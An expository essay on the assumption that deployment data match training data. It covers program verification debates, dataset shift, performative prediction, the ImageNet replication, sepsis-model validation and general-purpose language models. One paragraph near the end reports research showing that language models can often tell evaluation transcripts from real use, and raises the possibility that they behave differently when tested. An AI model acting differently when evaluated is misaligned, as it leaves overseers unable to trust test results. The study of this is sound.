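Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that learning from examples relies on deduction, even though it goes from cases people have seen to cases they haven't. They write that statistical inferences of every school are "deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions of stochastic models". This includes Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data come in, and which many philosophers regard as a logic of induction. A proof that a method approaches the truth as data accumulate is an ordinary mathematical proof, and it always includes an assumption that links future events to past data.

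A simple example is a pollster who draws names at random to infer something about the people she did not call. Her inference relies on the mathematics of random samples and on her ability to draw one, which depends in practice on her list and her telephone.

Developers can sometimes sample at random, as a pollster does. Suppose a hospital wants to classify a million X-rays in its archive. The developers draw a few thousand at random, have radiologists label them, train a classifier on them and apply it to the rest. The random draw makes the labeled and unlabeled images exchangeable, which was enough for the proof with the swapped pairs, so the developers need no theory of how the images came about. They can't do this for a classifier that has to work on next year's patients, because nobody can sample X-rays that haven't been taken yet.

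### What verifiers replied to Smith

If program verification and learning guarantees each depend on a premise that the proof does not establish, Smith's criticism of program verification and the replies to it also apply to learning guarantees.

The philosopher James Fetzer started a dispute in 1988 by arguing that nobody can prove how a program will behave on a physical machine, because people know physical things only from experience and never with mathematical certainty. The logician Jon Barwise replied in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that all applied mathematics is in this position. Mathematicians either state axioms about the world and deduce consequences, or build a model out of numbers and sets and prove theorems about it. Either way, they show that the result is true of the world *if* the axioms are true or the model fits. They usually can't prove that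 this condition holds, but they can have good reason to trust a model that has predicted well. Barwise accepted the gap that Smith had pointed out but still thought verification was an effective way to get more reliable programs.

Barwise warned against what he called the *Fallacy of Identification*, treating a model as if it were the thing it models. An error in his own article led to an example. He had quoted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare as claiming that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to point out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment" without an ellipsis. Barwise replied that restoring the words would not settle what Hoare meant. "Environment" can refer to a program's physical surroundings or to a mathematical object that represents them. In machine learning,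 "the distribution" can similarly refer to the actual stream of patients at a hospital or to the P of a theorem.

Barwise sided with Smith on the larger question. Engineers need a reliable model of a system's surroundings, including its users, to show that the whole system will do its job. They understand computers well because people build them. But a model of a user might have to cover her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her skill with a mouse, and Barwise thought the solar system "a piece of cake" to model by comparison. He attributed many bugs in released programs to situations that nobody had anticipated.

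In *Limiting Program Verification*, Peter Ladkin (1996) denies that every computer system depends on a model in Smith's sense. A wind-tunnel model of an aircraft is a separate object, so one can ask how closely it resembles the aircraft. But the number five may be a feature of a bowl of five oranges, as some philosophers of mathematics hold. A person who counts the oranges describes the bowl accurately, even though the count leaves out their color. Ladkin grants that a drug-dosing system needs a model of the wind-tunnel kind, but he argues that a program that calculates greatest common divisors does not. Programmers can prove that such a program meets its requirement unless the hardware fails.

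Ladkin also adapts George Berkeley's objection to John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas of objects. Berkeley objected that nobody could then compare an idea with its object to check its accuracy. Ladkin argues that engineers who could reach the world only through a model likewise could not tell whether the model fitted. If they can tell, they must have some access to the world itself, and then they can at least sometimes describe it directly in the specification.

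This argument shows that engineers can check the things they have thought of. The designers at Thule could observe the moon as easily as anyone, but they left it out. Unlike leaving out the color of an orange, this omission mattered. Inferring from a radar signal that missiles are coming requires a premise such as "only missiles return signals like this", and the moon makes that premise false.

Ladkin's most useful suggestion for learned systems is to write specifications that promise "either the hardware has failed or the system will do X" instead of just "the system will do X". He insists that this is more than a trick, because if X does not happen, the customer knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Engineers can write a learning guarantee in the same form, promising that either Q differs from P or the risk is probably at most ε. When the X-ray classifier errs on 16%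 of images after passing a valid test, its developers should look for a change in the images before looking for a fault in the learning algorithm.

Ladkin knew of no similar safeguard against mistaken requirements, which he considered the logical weak point of a system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a stronger claim in a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

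### What a sample covers without a description

An environment model covers only what its writers thought of, while the i.i.d. assumption refers to a source of examples and so covers whatever that source contains. If the engineers at Thule had trained a classifier on several months of recorded radar signals, the recordings would have included echoes from the moon. Nobody would have had to foresee those echoes, as long as somebody labeled them "no attack". Similarly, Barwise found users hard to model, but a sample of what they do reflects their beliefs and habits without requiring a theory of psychology.

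But a sample contains only what happened while someone was collecting it. If an event shows up in one recording out of a thousand, the probability that it is missing from all of 5,000 independent recordings is about 0.7%, and from all of 500 it is about 61%. At Thule, the event that mattered most, a Soviet missile attack, had never happened. There were no recordings of one, so a classifier that always output "no attack" would have had zero risk under P. To train a more useful classifier, the engineers would have had to simulate attacks using their own model of what an attack looks like.

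### Averages and single failures

A learning bound limits an average, so it can hold even if the system fails every time a certain situation arises. Suppose a radar station classifies one recording a minute, and the moon causes a false alarm in ten of each day's 1,440 recordings. The risk is about 0.7%, within a bound of 1%, but the first false alarm violates a requirement such as "the alarm sounds only when missiles are approaching".

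The developers can ask for a smaller ε. With a class of a million rules, one of them perfect, about 18,500 independent recordings are enough to bound the error at 0.1% with 99% confidence, which would rule out this classifier. But some other situation might still arise in one recording out of 5,000, and the new classifier could fail in it every time.

Verification sometimes needs probabilities in E too, because engineers also write requirements about failure rates. But when E supports it, they can deduce a requirement that covers every case, as they did for the lift. Even if all the premises of the PAC guarantee are true, no one can deduce from it that a particular future case will meet such a requirement.

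### How the world responds to the system

The lift's E includes how far the car travels after the computer switches off the motor, so it describes how the world responds to something the machine does. The i.i.d. assumption includes no such responses. If Q = P, the cases in deployment have the same distribution whichever predictor the developers install.

If predictions change the later data, the later distribution depends on the predictor h and would have to be written Q_h. For example, if a hospital treats patients early because a classifier flagged them, fewer of its later X-rays will show advanced pneumonia. A sample from P contains no information about this effect unless the hospital was already using the classifier when the developers collected the sample. Someone has to describe how doctors act on the predictions and how patients respond to treatment, and these descriptions are environment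 assertions of the kind Jackson collected in E.

### The choice of inputs and labels

Before anyone collects examples, developers have to decide what counts as an input and what counts as a label. This decision is a model in Smith's sense, and the i.i.d. assumption leaves it unexamined.

In the example of the traffic light with a metal detector under the road, a learning algorithm that receives only the detector's signal cannot tell a waiting cyclist from an empty road, even if thousands of cyclists passed while the developers were collecting data. The pairs of signal and label may still be i.i.d. The missed cyclists will show up as errors in the test if a roadside observer supplied the labels, but not if the developers also took the labels from the detector.

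The X-ray classifier has the same problem, because its risk is only its rate of disagreement with the recorded labels. Suppose the labels come from one radiologist, who overlooks a certain kind of pneumonia. A classifier that overlooks it too can have a risk of zero. The hospital, like the user of Smith's factoring program, gets what the developers specified rather than what it wanted.

The i.i.d. assumption therefore replaces only part of an environment model, the list of facts in E. Developers still have to choose the terms in which to describe the world, and that choice can be wrong in the way Smith described.

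### Whether anything justifies the premise

Leibniz objected to Bernoulli that causes do not stay the same. Vovk accepts the objection and calls the i.i.d. assumption "very limited", but he thinks the real question is whether it is a good place to start, since more realistic cases may reduce to it in some way. He says his views on this have shifted over the years and he is still uncertain.

In a particular case, one can at least investigate whether the causes have changed. David Hume raised a more general problem in the eighteenth century. Any regularity observed so far could stop tomorrow without contradiction. A principle that the future resembles the past would justify expecting it to continue, but the evidence for that principle is that it has worked in the past, and relying on that evidence already assumes the principle. The assumption that Q = P is a precise version of the same principle,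 and no number of examples from P can prove it.

Gelman and Shalizi think this line of argument is "pretty much right" as far as general principles go. They follow the philosopher John Norton, who holds that scientists do not need a general principle because they rely on particular facts. A chemist can infer the melting point of bismuth from very few samples because the physical properties of an element are known to be uniform, without having to assume that nature as a whole is uniform.

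This is also how developers could support Q = P. A clinic that wants to use the X-ray classifier can check whether it has the same scanner as the hospitals in the sample, admits similar patients and orders X-rays for similar reasons. Each is a short statement about the environment that someone can investigate, like the lift's stopping distance. Anyone who wants to justify applying the theorem therefore has to write at least part of an environment model, even though the theorem itself does not require one.

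According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced PAC learning to philosophers in a series of lectures, and he and Sanjeev Kulkarni elaborated it in a 2007 book. Harman and Kulkarni treat induction as a question about which methods are reliable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that a finite VC dimension makes reliable learning possible whatever the distribution P. This result helps someone decide which methods to trust under the i.i.d. assumption, but it doesn't address doubts about whether the next cases will come from P at all.

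The encyclopedia describes another tradition, which goes back to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s and does not require probabilities. An ornithologist might conjecture that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven, and give up the conjecture as soon as a raven of another color appears. She will eventually settle on an answer that is right for all the ravens anyone observes, whatever their order. A skeptic who refuses to generalize will never reach the right answer if all ravens are black. This defense of generalizing is compatible with Hume's point that the next raven may be white. It also sets no limit on how long the ornithologist may take to reach the right answer, whereas under the i.i.d. assumption 370 examples were enough to choose among a million rules.

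### The charge of circularity

Kim and Kang object to the PAC guarantee itself. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) argues that to satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, a machine would already have to learn that its examples share a certain distribution, so an explanation of learning that relies on the assumption presupposes what it is meant to explain. Their later paper, *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026), restricts the objection to machines that try to learn a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, and offers a proof.

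Under a strict definition of learning, a machine has learned a quantity only if it can derive the value from arithmetic, definitions and its record of observations. No finite record implies that all future data will be i.i.d., so a derivation that uses this premise is valid but does not count as learning.

To show that it is also circular, they suppose that the true chance of rain is α on some days and β on others. The forecaster is wrong on the days when her forecast differs from the true chance. She cannot tell from the weather which days these are, since rain can occur whether its chance was 30% or 90%. The i.i.d. assumption would help, because it guarantees that every day in the sample has the same chance of rain. But to pick out such days, she would have to know the chance of rain on each day, which is what she was trying to learn.

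This argument does not affect the classifiers for which people usually want PAC guarantees. These classifiers predict labels, so the developers of the X-ray classifier could count 48 errors among 1,000 images without knowing any true probability. The proof also relies on a definition of PAC learning in which the machine must be able to compute its error, while the usual definition requires only that the error is probably small.

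Even in the case of rain, "circular" seems the wrong word, because the forecaster's conclusion is not among her premises. She assumes that every day has the same chance of rain, but not what that chance is. She estimates that chance from the record, which could give 20% or 70%. If the chance is the same every day and the days are independent, the proportion of rainy days among 1,000 will be within 4.3 percentage points of the true chance with 95% confidence. The remaining objection is that nothing in the record proves the premise, which is Hume's problem.

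Kim and Kang also give an example of learning that meets their standard. They imagine a collection of every sentence people have used up to a certain time, and define a sentence's probability as its frequency in the collection. A machine with the whole collection could compute this by counting, without assuming anything about how the sentences came about. But the frequency describes only past use, and Kim and Kang avoid the i.i.d. assumption by making no predictions beyond the collection. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover sentences outside it, and state that case as an open problem.

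### Whether a conditional is enough

Kim and Kang concede that the PAC derivation is valid and highly valuable for working out how many examples a learner needs. A defender of learning theory might reply that nobody claimed more. The theorem is conditional, and proving that the risk will be low *if* Q = P does not require asserting that Q = P.

This argument is right as a defense of the theorem. Barwise said the same about applied mathematics in general, and applying a theorem in the wrong circumstances does not invalidate its proof.

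The conditional is less help to a hospital about to buy the classifier, because it remains true even though the classifier errs on 16% of images in use, and would remain true if the figure were 60%. Before the hospital can rely on the bound, somebody has to assert that Q = P, and they need evidence for it.

The lift engineers must also make a claim about the future, since the brake must still stop the car within about 8 inches next year. But they know what to measure, and can find out how fast brakes wear and schedule inspections accordingly. A developer who has only the i.i.d. assumption has no basis for such a schedule, because the assumption doesn't specify which features of the world might change or how quickly.

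### Where verified systems fail

If a proof leaves only its premises open to doubt, the faults in a verified program should lie in those premises. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for faults in three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a distributed system, which runs on several computers that coordinate over a network, and each came with computer-checked proofs. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs. Many had serious consequences, such as crashing servers, giving clients incorrect results or invalidating the guarantees of the proofs.

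The bugs came from violations of a wide range of assumptions about things outside the verified code. According to a passage quoted in Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the researchers found the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the rest of the computer. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they specifically looked for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search.

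Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a verified system can have bugs. The system relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its designers may be wrong about how the operating system behaves. The specification can also guarantee too much or too little, for instance about whether the system carries out a request at most once.

Fonseca and colleagues contrasted the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the known bugs of unverified distributed systems. In the same mailing-list discussion, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers have checked by other methods for the same cost. His objection concerns whether proofs are worth the money. It doesn't affect the finding that the 16 bugs were where Smith and Barwise would have expected them. The study covered only three systems, so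 it cannot show how common such bugs are in verified programs generally.

Each bug involved an assumption about a particular component, so a programmer can fix either the component or the assumption. When Q = P is false, developers have less information about what to fix. They can tell from a 16% error rate in deployment that the premise failed, but they still have to discover that hospital B now supplies half the images.

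### Written operating domains in aviation

Aviation authorities have begun to ask for both kinds of premise. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, published the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. They wanted developers to write down the conditions in which a learned component will operate, and to train and test it on data that represent those conditions. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning calls for both, as does the joint draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards.

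For a camera system that finds the runway, such an *operating domain* might list runway widths, approach angles, times of day and visibility levels. It is an environment model that people can read and dispute. An inspector can forbid using the system outside the listed conditions, and an engineer can search the data for gaps, such as having no images of wet runways at dusk.

The i.i.d. assumption is still needed alongside the list, because the list specifies which conditions may occur but not how often, and risk depends on how often they occur. If the X-ray classifier's operating domain were "images from hospitals A and B", the change of mixture that raised its risk would fall entirely within that domain.

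Developers can measure the error rate separately under each condition, as with the two hospitals, but the number of test images needed grows quickly with the number of features. Five features with four ranges each make 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for each, would require over a million images.

The list also covers only the conditions its writers think of. If none of them thinks of a low sun behind the runway, the developers can collect data for every item on the list and still have no picture of one. A sample from real flights might have included it without anyone planning for it, if the flights took place at the right time of day.

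## How deployment data depart from training data

In the two-hospital example, Q differed from P only in the share of images from each hospital. A hospital might also buy a new scanner, admit sicker patients or change its definition of pneumonia. Any difference between P and Q is called a *dataset shift*, but these shifts affect a predictor in different ways.

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, collects early research on the subject. Amos Storkey's opening chapter sorts shifts by their causes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard definitions. The field needed them because some papers used "covariate shift" for cases where the label probabilities for a given input stay the same, and at least one used it for cases where they change.

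### Three kinds of shift

The definitions rest on two ways of writing the probability of an input x together with a label y:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The bar means "given". In the first version, P(x) is the probability of each X-ray, and P(y | x) is the probability of each diagnosis for that X-ray. In the second, P(y) is the probability of each diagnosis, and P(x | y) is the probability of each X-ray for a patient with that diagnosis. Both versions are true of every distribution, but they become different assumptions when someone claims that one factor has changed and the other hasn't.

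| | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is, P(x) | Label probabilities for a given input | Fewer people smoke, but smoking is as dangerous as before |
| Label shift | How common each label is, P(y) | The inputs typical of each label | Pneumonia becomes more common, but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | Label probabilities for a given input | How common each input is | Doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension |

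Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems where the inputs causally determine the label, and label shift (which they call "prior probability shift") only for problems where the label causally determines the inputs. Medical diagnosis usually belongs to the second group, because a disease causes its symptoms.

Storkey describes a model that predicts from people's smoking habits whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban then changes those habits. If the model gives the right probability for every habit, it will still do so after the ban. A model that is only approximately right may do worse. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can be accurate where most of the training inputs lie and far off elsewhere.

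Under label shift, a probability that was correct in training can be wrong in deployment. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. In a training sample where half the patients have pneumonia, 89% of those with the shadow have the disease (0.40 out of 0.45). In a clinic where only 5% have pneumonia, the figure is 30% (0.04 out of 0.135), although the shadow is still present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Developers often cause this shift deliberately. As Storkey explains, when one class is rare they may discard many examples of the common class, because a sample with enough rare cases would otherwise be too large to process.

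In the hypertension example, a patient with a systolic pressure of 135 might be healthy under the old threshold and ill under the new one. The inputs look the same, so nobody could detect the change without new labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three. They describe cases where both factors change at once as rarer and currently impossible to solve.

Such cases may be more common than that. Storkey suspects that the most common shift is a change in the proportions of data from different sources, as in the two-hospital example. Suppose one kind of image is equally common at both hospitals, but patients with such an image have pneumonia 20% of the time at hospital A and 60% of the time at hospital B. If 90% of the data come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B, the probability of pneumonia given this image is 24%. If half come from each, it is 40%.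 The label probabilities change even though nothing changes within either hospital. If other kinds of image are more common at one hospital than at the other, the frequencies of the inputs change too.

Developers often can't tell from unlabeled deployment images which kind of shift has occurred. In the shadow example, the share of X-rays that show the shadow falls from 45% in training to 13.5% in the clinic. If this is a label shift, a patient with the shadow has a 30% chance of pneumonia. If it is a covariate shift, the chance is still 89%. The images are the same in either case, so developers who want to correct for the shift must first judge what caused it.

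### Selection bias and inputs missing from training

One common cause of shift is the way examples get into the training sample. Let s = 1 if a case from the population enters the sample and s = 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(x, y) = Q(x, y) · Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1)

where the division only makes the probabilities add up to one. If every case has the same chance of selection, P equals Q. If the chance depends only on the input, the result can be a covariate shift, and if it depends only on the label, a label shift.

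If it depends on both, any of the three kinds can result. Suppose that 100 patients have a faint shadow on their X-rays and 20 of them have pneumonia. All 20 return to the hospital and enter its records, but only 20 of the 80 healthy patients do. In the records, half the patients with a faint shadow have pneumonia, but the true figure is one in five.

Selection can also exclude some inputs entirely. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. If it rejects everyone below a certain income, it has those applicants' forms but no repayment outcomes for them. A hospital might train a classifier on X-rays of adults and then use it on children. Two predictors could agree on every adult and disagree on every child, and no sample from P would show which was better on children. Reweighting the training examples, a common correction for covariate shift, can't help because the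 sample contains no children.

New equipment can have the same effect. Storkey describes a measurement x = f(x₀), where x₀ is an underlying state that nobody observes directly. If a new scanner changes f, healthy lungs may produce an image brighter than any in the training sample, even though the patients and their diseases are the same as before.

### Predictions that change their own data

The predictor itself can also cause shift. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of using past data to predict congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, it will no longer be accurate. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants have a reason to buy Oxfords, which won't make them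 any more likely to repay.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The deployment distribution Q_h then depends on the predictor h, as it did for the hospital that treats flagged patients early.

A predictor h is *performatively stable* if no other predictor in the class has a lower risk under Q_h, the distribution that h causes. Retraining on the data that a stable predictor generates would therefore return the same predictor. A predictor is *performatively optimal* if its risk under the distribution it causes is as low as possible. These are different properties, as one of their examples shows when put into numbers.

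Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to a riskier group and half to a safer one. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. A higher prediction leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each group's default rate rises or falls by one percentage point for every four percentage points the bank raises or lowers its prediction for that group.

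The bank learns from its records to predict a 70% chance of default for the riskier group, and 75% of them then default. It retrains and predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. Further retraining brings the prediction ever closer to 76.67%, where it matches the default rate. This stable predictor has an average squared error of 0.179. The optimal predictor has an error of 0.170, but it predicts 90% for the riskier group, of whom 80% then default. Overstating the probability lowers the error because it pushes people toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

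Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond to the predictor. If the predictor's parameters change by d, the distribution moves by at most εd, measured by how far one must shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one. The other two numbers describe the loss function, which scores the errors. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change, and its upward curvature in the parameters is at least γ.

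The proof compares two predictors whose parameters are a distance d apart. The distributions they cause differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss under the two distributions differ by at most εβd. Because each average loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, their lowest points are at most εβd/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same predictor from any starting point. In the bank example, each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable predictor.

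Retraining can fail when the response is too strong. Suppose operators avoid a link whenever the model predicts congestion and crowd onto it whenever the model predicts it will be clear. Each prediction then causes the opposite outcome, and a model retrained on the latest data will alternate between the two predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues also show that with a loss that doesn't curve upward, retraining can go back and forth even if ε is tiny. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), restates the result and adds that retraining fully converges only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice developers stop once the changes are small enough.

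Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the distribution depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. This is closer to how people respond, since they see only the predictions. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They prove that this converges for a broader class of problems, and it also converged faster in their experiments.

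The theory still assumes that the same predictor produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. A recession that made borrowers react more strongly to interest rates would violate this assumption, just as a new scanner violates Q = P. We can't determine ε from old records either, and in their experiments Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but had to simulate the applicants' reactions.

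### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to measure how much accuracy is lost when nobody intends any shift. They made a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that had been the standard measure of progress in image recognition for most of a decade. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, to check the labels using the original instructions.

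Every model they tested did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. A more plausible explanation was that researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same test images, so that the scores had become too flattering. In that case the newest models, which had benefited most from this process, should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose less. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

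new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so a model that was ten points better than another on the old images was about eleven points better on the new ones. Seldin's textbook says that many popular public datasets are heavily overfitted, but for these two the evidence points the other way.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected, so the new test set seemed to be slightly harder. They could not say exactly how the distributions differed because nobody had a precise definition of either.

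Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed much of the accuracy drop to how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had measured the share of workers who agreed that each image matched its label, then chosen new images so that these shares had the same distribution as in the original test set. But each share came from only about ten workers, so it was noisy.

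Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with coins. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times. About one in a thousand of the fair coins lands heads every time, and the person picks these as a match for the first pile. On the next ten flips, about half of their results will be tails. In the same way, many new images seemed as clear as the originals only by chance, because of which ten workers judged them. Chance had less effect on the original images because the makers of ImageNet had already removed most of the unclear ones.

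To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% agreed with the label of an original image and 80.7% with the label of a new one. The earlier measurements had shown slightly higher agreement for the new images. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point (±1.0) fall remained unexplained.

The models did make more errors on the new images, and the correction explains why those images were harder. A careful team had followed the documented procedure and checked the result against the most relevant statistic it knew of, yet Q still differed from P by enough to lower accuracy by about eight points.

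### Whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar lines by comparing many models on several other pairs of distributions, including satellite images from different years and regions and wildlife photographs from different cameras. With suitably rescaled axes, accuracy before the shift often predicted accuracy after it very well. The relation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

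Where the linear relationship between accuracy under P and accuracy under Q holds, developers can choose between models using only data from P. To predict the chosen model's accuracy under Q, however, they must first test other models on data from Q. By the ImageNet formula, a model with 80% accuracy on the old images has a predicted accuracy of 68.6% on the new ones, but researchers could derive that formula only after collecting the new images and testing models on them.

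More recent work suggests that the line can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models that were more accurate before the shift tended to be less accurate after it. They found such groups, which sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

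Average accuracy can conceal this. Suppose a model improves from 70% to 82% on four fifths of the shifted images and falls from 50% to 30% on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises from 66% to 71.6%, even though it now gets most of the second group wrong. If those images come mainly from one clinic, that clinic would be better off with the older model.

Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing would give 0.5.

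At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had it. The difference in AUC cannot be attributed entirely to a change in patients, because the result also depends on how one defines sepsis and which scores one counts. But for a hospital that had relied on the company's figures, the effect was much the same whatever the cause.

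### What "the same distribution" means for a general-purpose model

An ImageNet classifier has one task, and ImageNet's makers recorded how they collected the images. A general-purpose language model responds to whatever people ask, so it has no single task and no obvious Q. P is also unclear, because the data have a different distribution at each stage of training. Developers typically train such a model first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then on examples of good answers, and often on scores given to its own answers.

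Q = P holds if the task is defined narrowly as predicting the next word of text drawn from the same collection as the training data. If developers set aside some of that collection at random, the model's errors on it give a fair estimate of its risk under P. But few people use the model to continue those documents. They want working code or a letter to a landlord, and the estimate doesn't measure how well the model writes either.

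A company could instead draw 1,000 of last month's requests at random and have experts judge the answers. Like the pollster's sample, this one can be used to estimate the error rate on all of last month's requests, with a margin of about 4.3 points. It provides little information about any particular customer, whose requests have their own distribution Q. If a law firm sends one request in a thousand, the sample will contain about one of them, and the model could be wrong on 60% of the firm's questions while its overall error rate is 5%.

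The experts' judgments are also part of the distribution. Later tests may confirm a diagnosis from an X-ray, but a letter to a landlord has no single right answer, so a different panel might reject letters that the first one accepted. Next month's requests may change too, partly because of the model. People who find that it can write a short program will ask for a longer one. A distribution that changes in response to the model is called performative.

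The widest choice, everything people might ever ask, doesn't determine a risk because it has no frequencies attached. The operating domain of an aircraft system is the same kind of list. Someone who tests a model on 50 kinds of task and reports the mean supplies the frequencies by giving each kind a weight of 2%. For a general-purpose model, then, Q = P is neither true nor false until someone specifies whose requests it refers to, over what period and by whose judgment.

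Tests of these models can differ from real use in a way the models can detect. A model that detects the difference might behave differently in the two situations, which would make good test results weak evidence about real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. The models could often tell the difference when asked, but the experiment doesn't show that they behaved differently because of it. Still, if a person or model can reliably separate test cases from real ones, the two don't come from the same distribution.

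### Whether matching distributions are the best case

Developers of general-purpose models choose much of their training data, so they could try to bring P closer to Q. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that a perfect match is not always ideal, provided that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe that they exist.

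Earlier papers had found cases where a particular learning method did better when the training and test distributions differed, but a better method might have removed the advantage. Pérez-Guijarro allows the best efficient method for each training distribution, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The construction resembles a code with a secret key. The task is to learn a function that assigns yes or no to every string of n bits. Anyone who has the n-bit key can compute the answers easily, but to anyone else they look like coin tosses. The exceptions are n special inputs, each of which has one bit of the key as its answer.

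Suppose n is 100 and the test cases are random strings. If the training examples are random strings too, each has a 100 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being a special input, so a learner will practically never see one and will do hardly better than guessing on new cases. If the training examples are instead drawn only from the special inputs, which will almost never appear in the test, 1,000 of them will reveal the whole key with a probability above 99%, and the learner can then answer every test case correctly.

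This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ keys, so by the formula for finite classes, 1,479 random examples are enough to bound the risk at 5% with 99% confidence. But the learner must find a key that fits those examples, and no efficient method can do this if the function is hard to reverse. With unlimited computing time, matching distributions would be enough.

Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on some training cases being far more informative than others and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. Similarly, teachers may choose instructive exercises rather than a random sample of the problems their students will meet.

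## Correcting a known kind of shift by reweighting

The developers of the X-ray classifier could have predicted its 16% error rate if they had known each hospital's error rate and its share of the images in deployment. *Importance weighting* generalizes this calculation by weighting each example according to how common such cases are under Q relative to P. Developers can then estimate risk under Q without labels from Q, but they have to know what kind of shift has occurred.

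### The weighting identity

Let e(x, y) be 1 if a predictor h gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

risk_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) · e(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] · e(x, y)

where the sums cover every combination of input and label. The second sum is the first with each term multiplied and divided by P(x, y). The ratio in brackets is the *importance weight*, w, so the risk under Q equals the average of w · e under P. Developers can therefore estimate it from n examples drawn from P by adding up the weights of the examples that h gets wrong and dividing by n.

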